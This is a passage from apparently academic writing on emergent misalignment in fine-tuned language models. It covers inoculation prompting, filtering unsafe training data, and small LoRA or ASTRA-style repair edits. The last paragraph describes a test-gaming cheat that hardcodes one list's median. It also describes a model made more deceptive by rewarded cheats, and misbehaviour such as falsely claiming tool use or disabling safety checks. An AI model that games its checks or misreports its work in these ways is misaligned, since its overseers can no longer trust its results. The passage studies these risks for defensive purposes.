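Inoculation prompting tries to tie the bad behaviour to a cue. A short instruction describing the unwanted trait precedes every training example, so the model learns to show the trait when that instruction is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. However, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes evidence that restoring the instruction, or even paraphrasing it, brings the broader misalignment back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but misalignment rates stayed well above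 zero.

Another approach is to remove harmful training examples. Reddy and colleagues dropped the 20% of a large instruction dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe replies. A standard jailbreak attack succeeded 37% of the time against a Qwen model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7% against one trained on the full dataset. A repair program could screen its own training examples this way, but the screening would probably have missed the insecure code, because the original models' gradients hardly distinguished it from secure code.

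### From fine-tuning to small edits

Changing only a few weights can still have a broad effect. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with a LoRA of rank 1. A rank-1 change, like the smallest possible patch for one input, adds a multiple of a single vector, $u$, to a layer's output. If $u$ points along a general feature, the change can affect the model's behaviour on many subjects.

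The difference lies in how each method determines $u$. Fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers can fit $u$ to whatever those answers have in common. ASTRA calculates its changes from the difference between particular right and wrong tokens, such as a closing parenthesis and a comma, so $u$ is less likely to capture a general feature. LoRA repairs are not restricted in this way, and repeated updates that are never reset come closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping as soon as the target behaviour is correct should reduce the risk, but none of these studies tested a patch made from one rejected answer.

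The content of the repair also matters. There is no reason for training on a correct median function to strengthen a bad character, and training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment. The greater danger is a faulty verifier that accepts a cheat, such as a function that recognises the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and returns 2.5. Rewarding many cheats like this would resemble the training that made o3-mini more deceptive. That model scored 0% on the general misalignment test, so developers who keep such repairs should also test whether their model cheats on new tasks, claims to have used tools it lacks, or disables safety checks.
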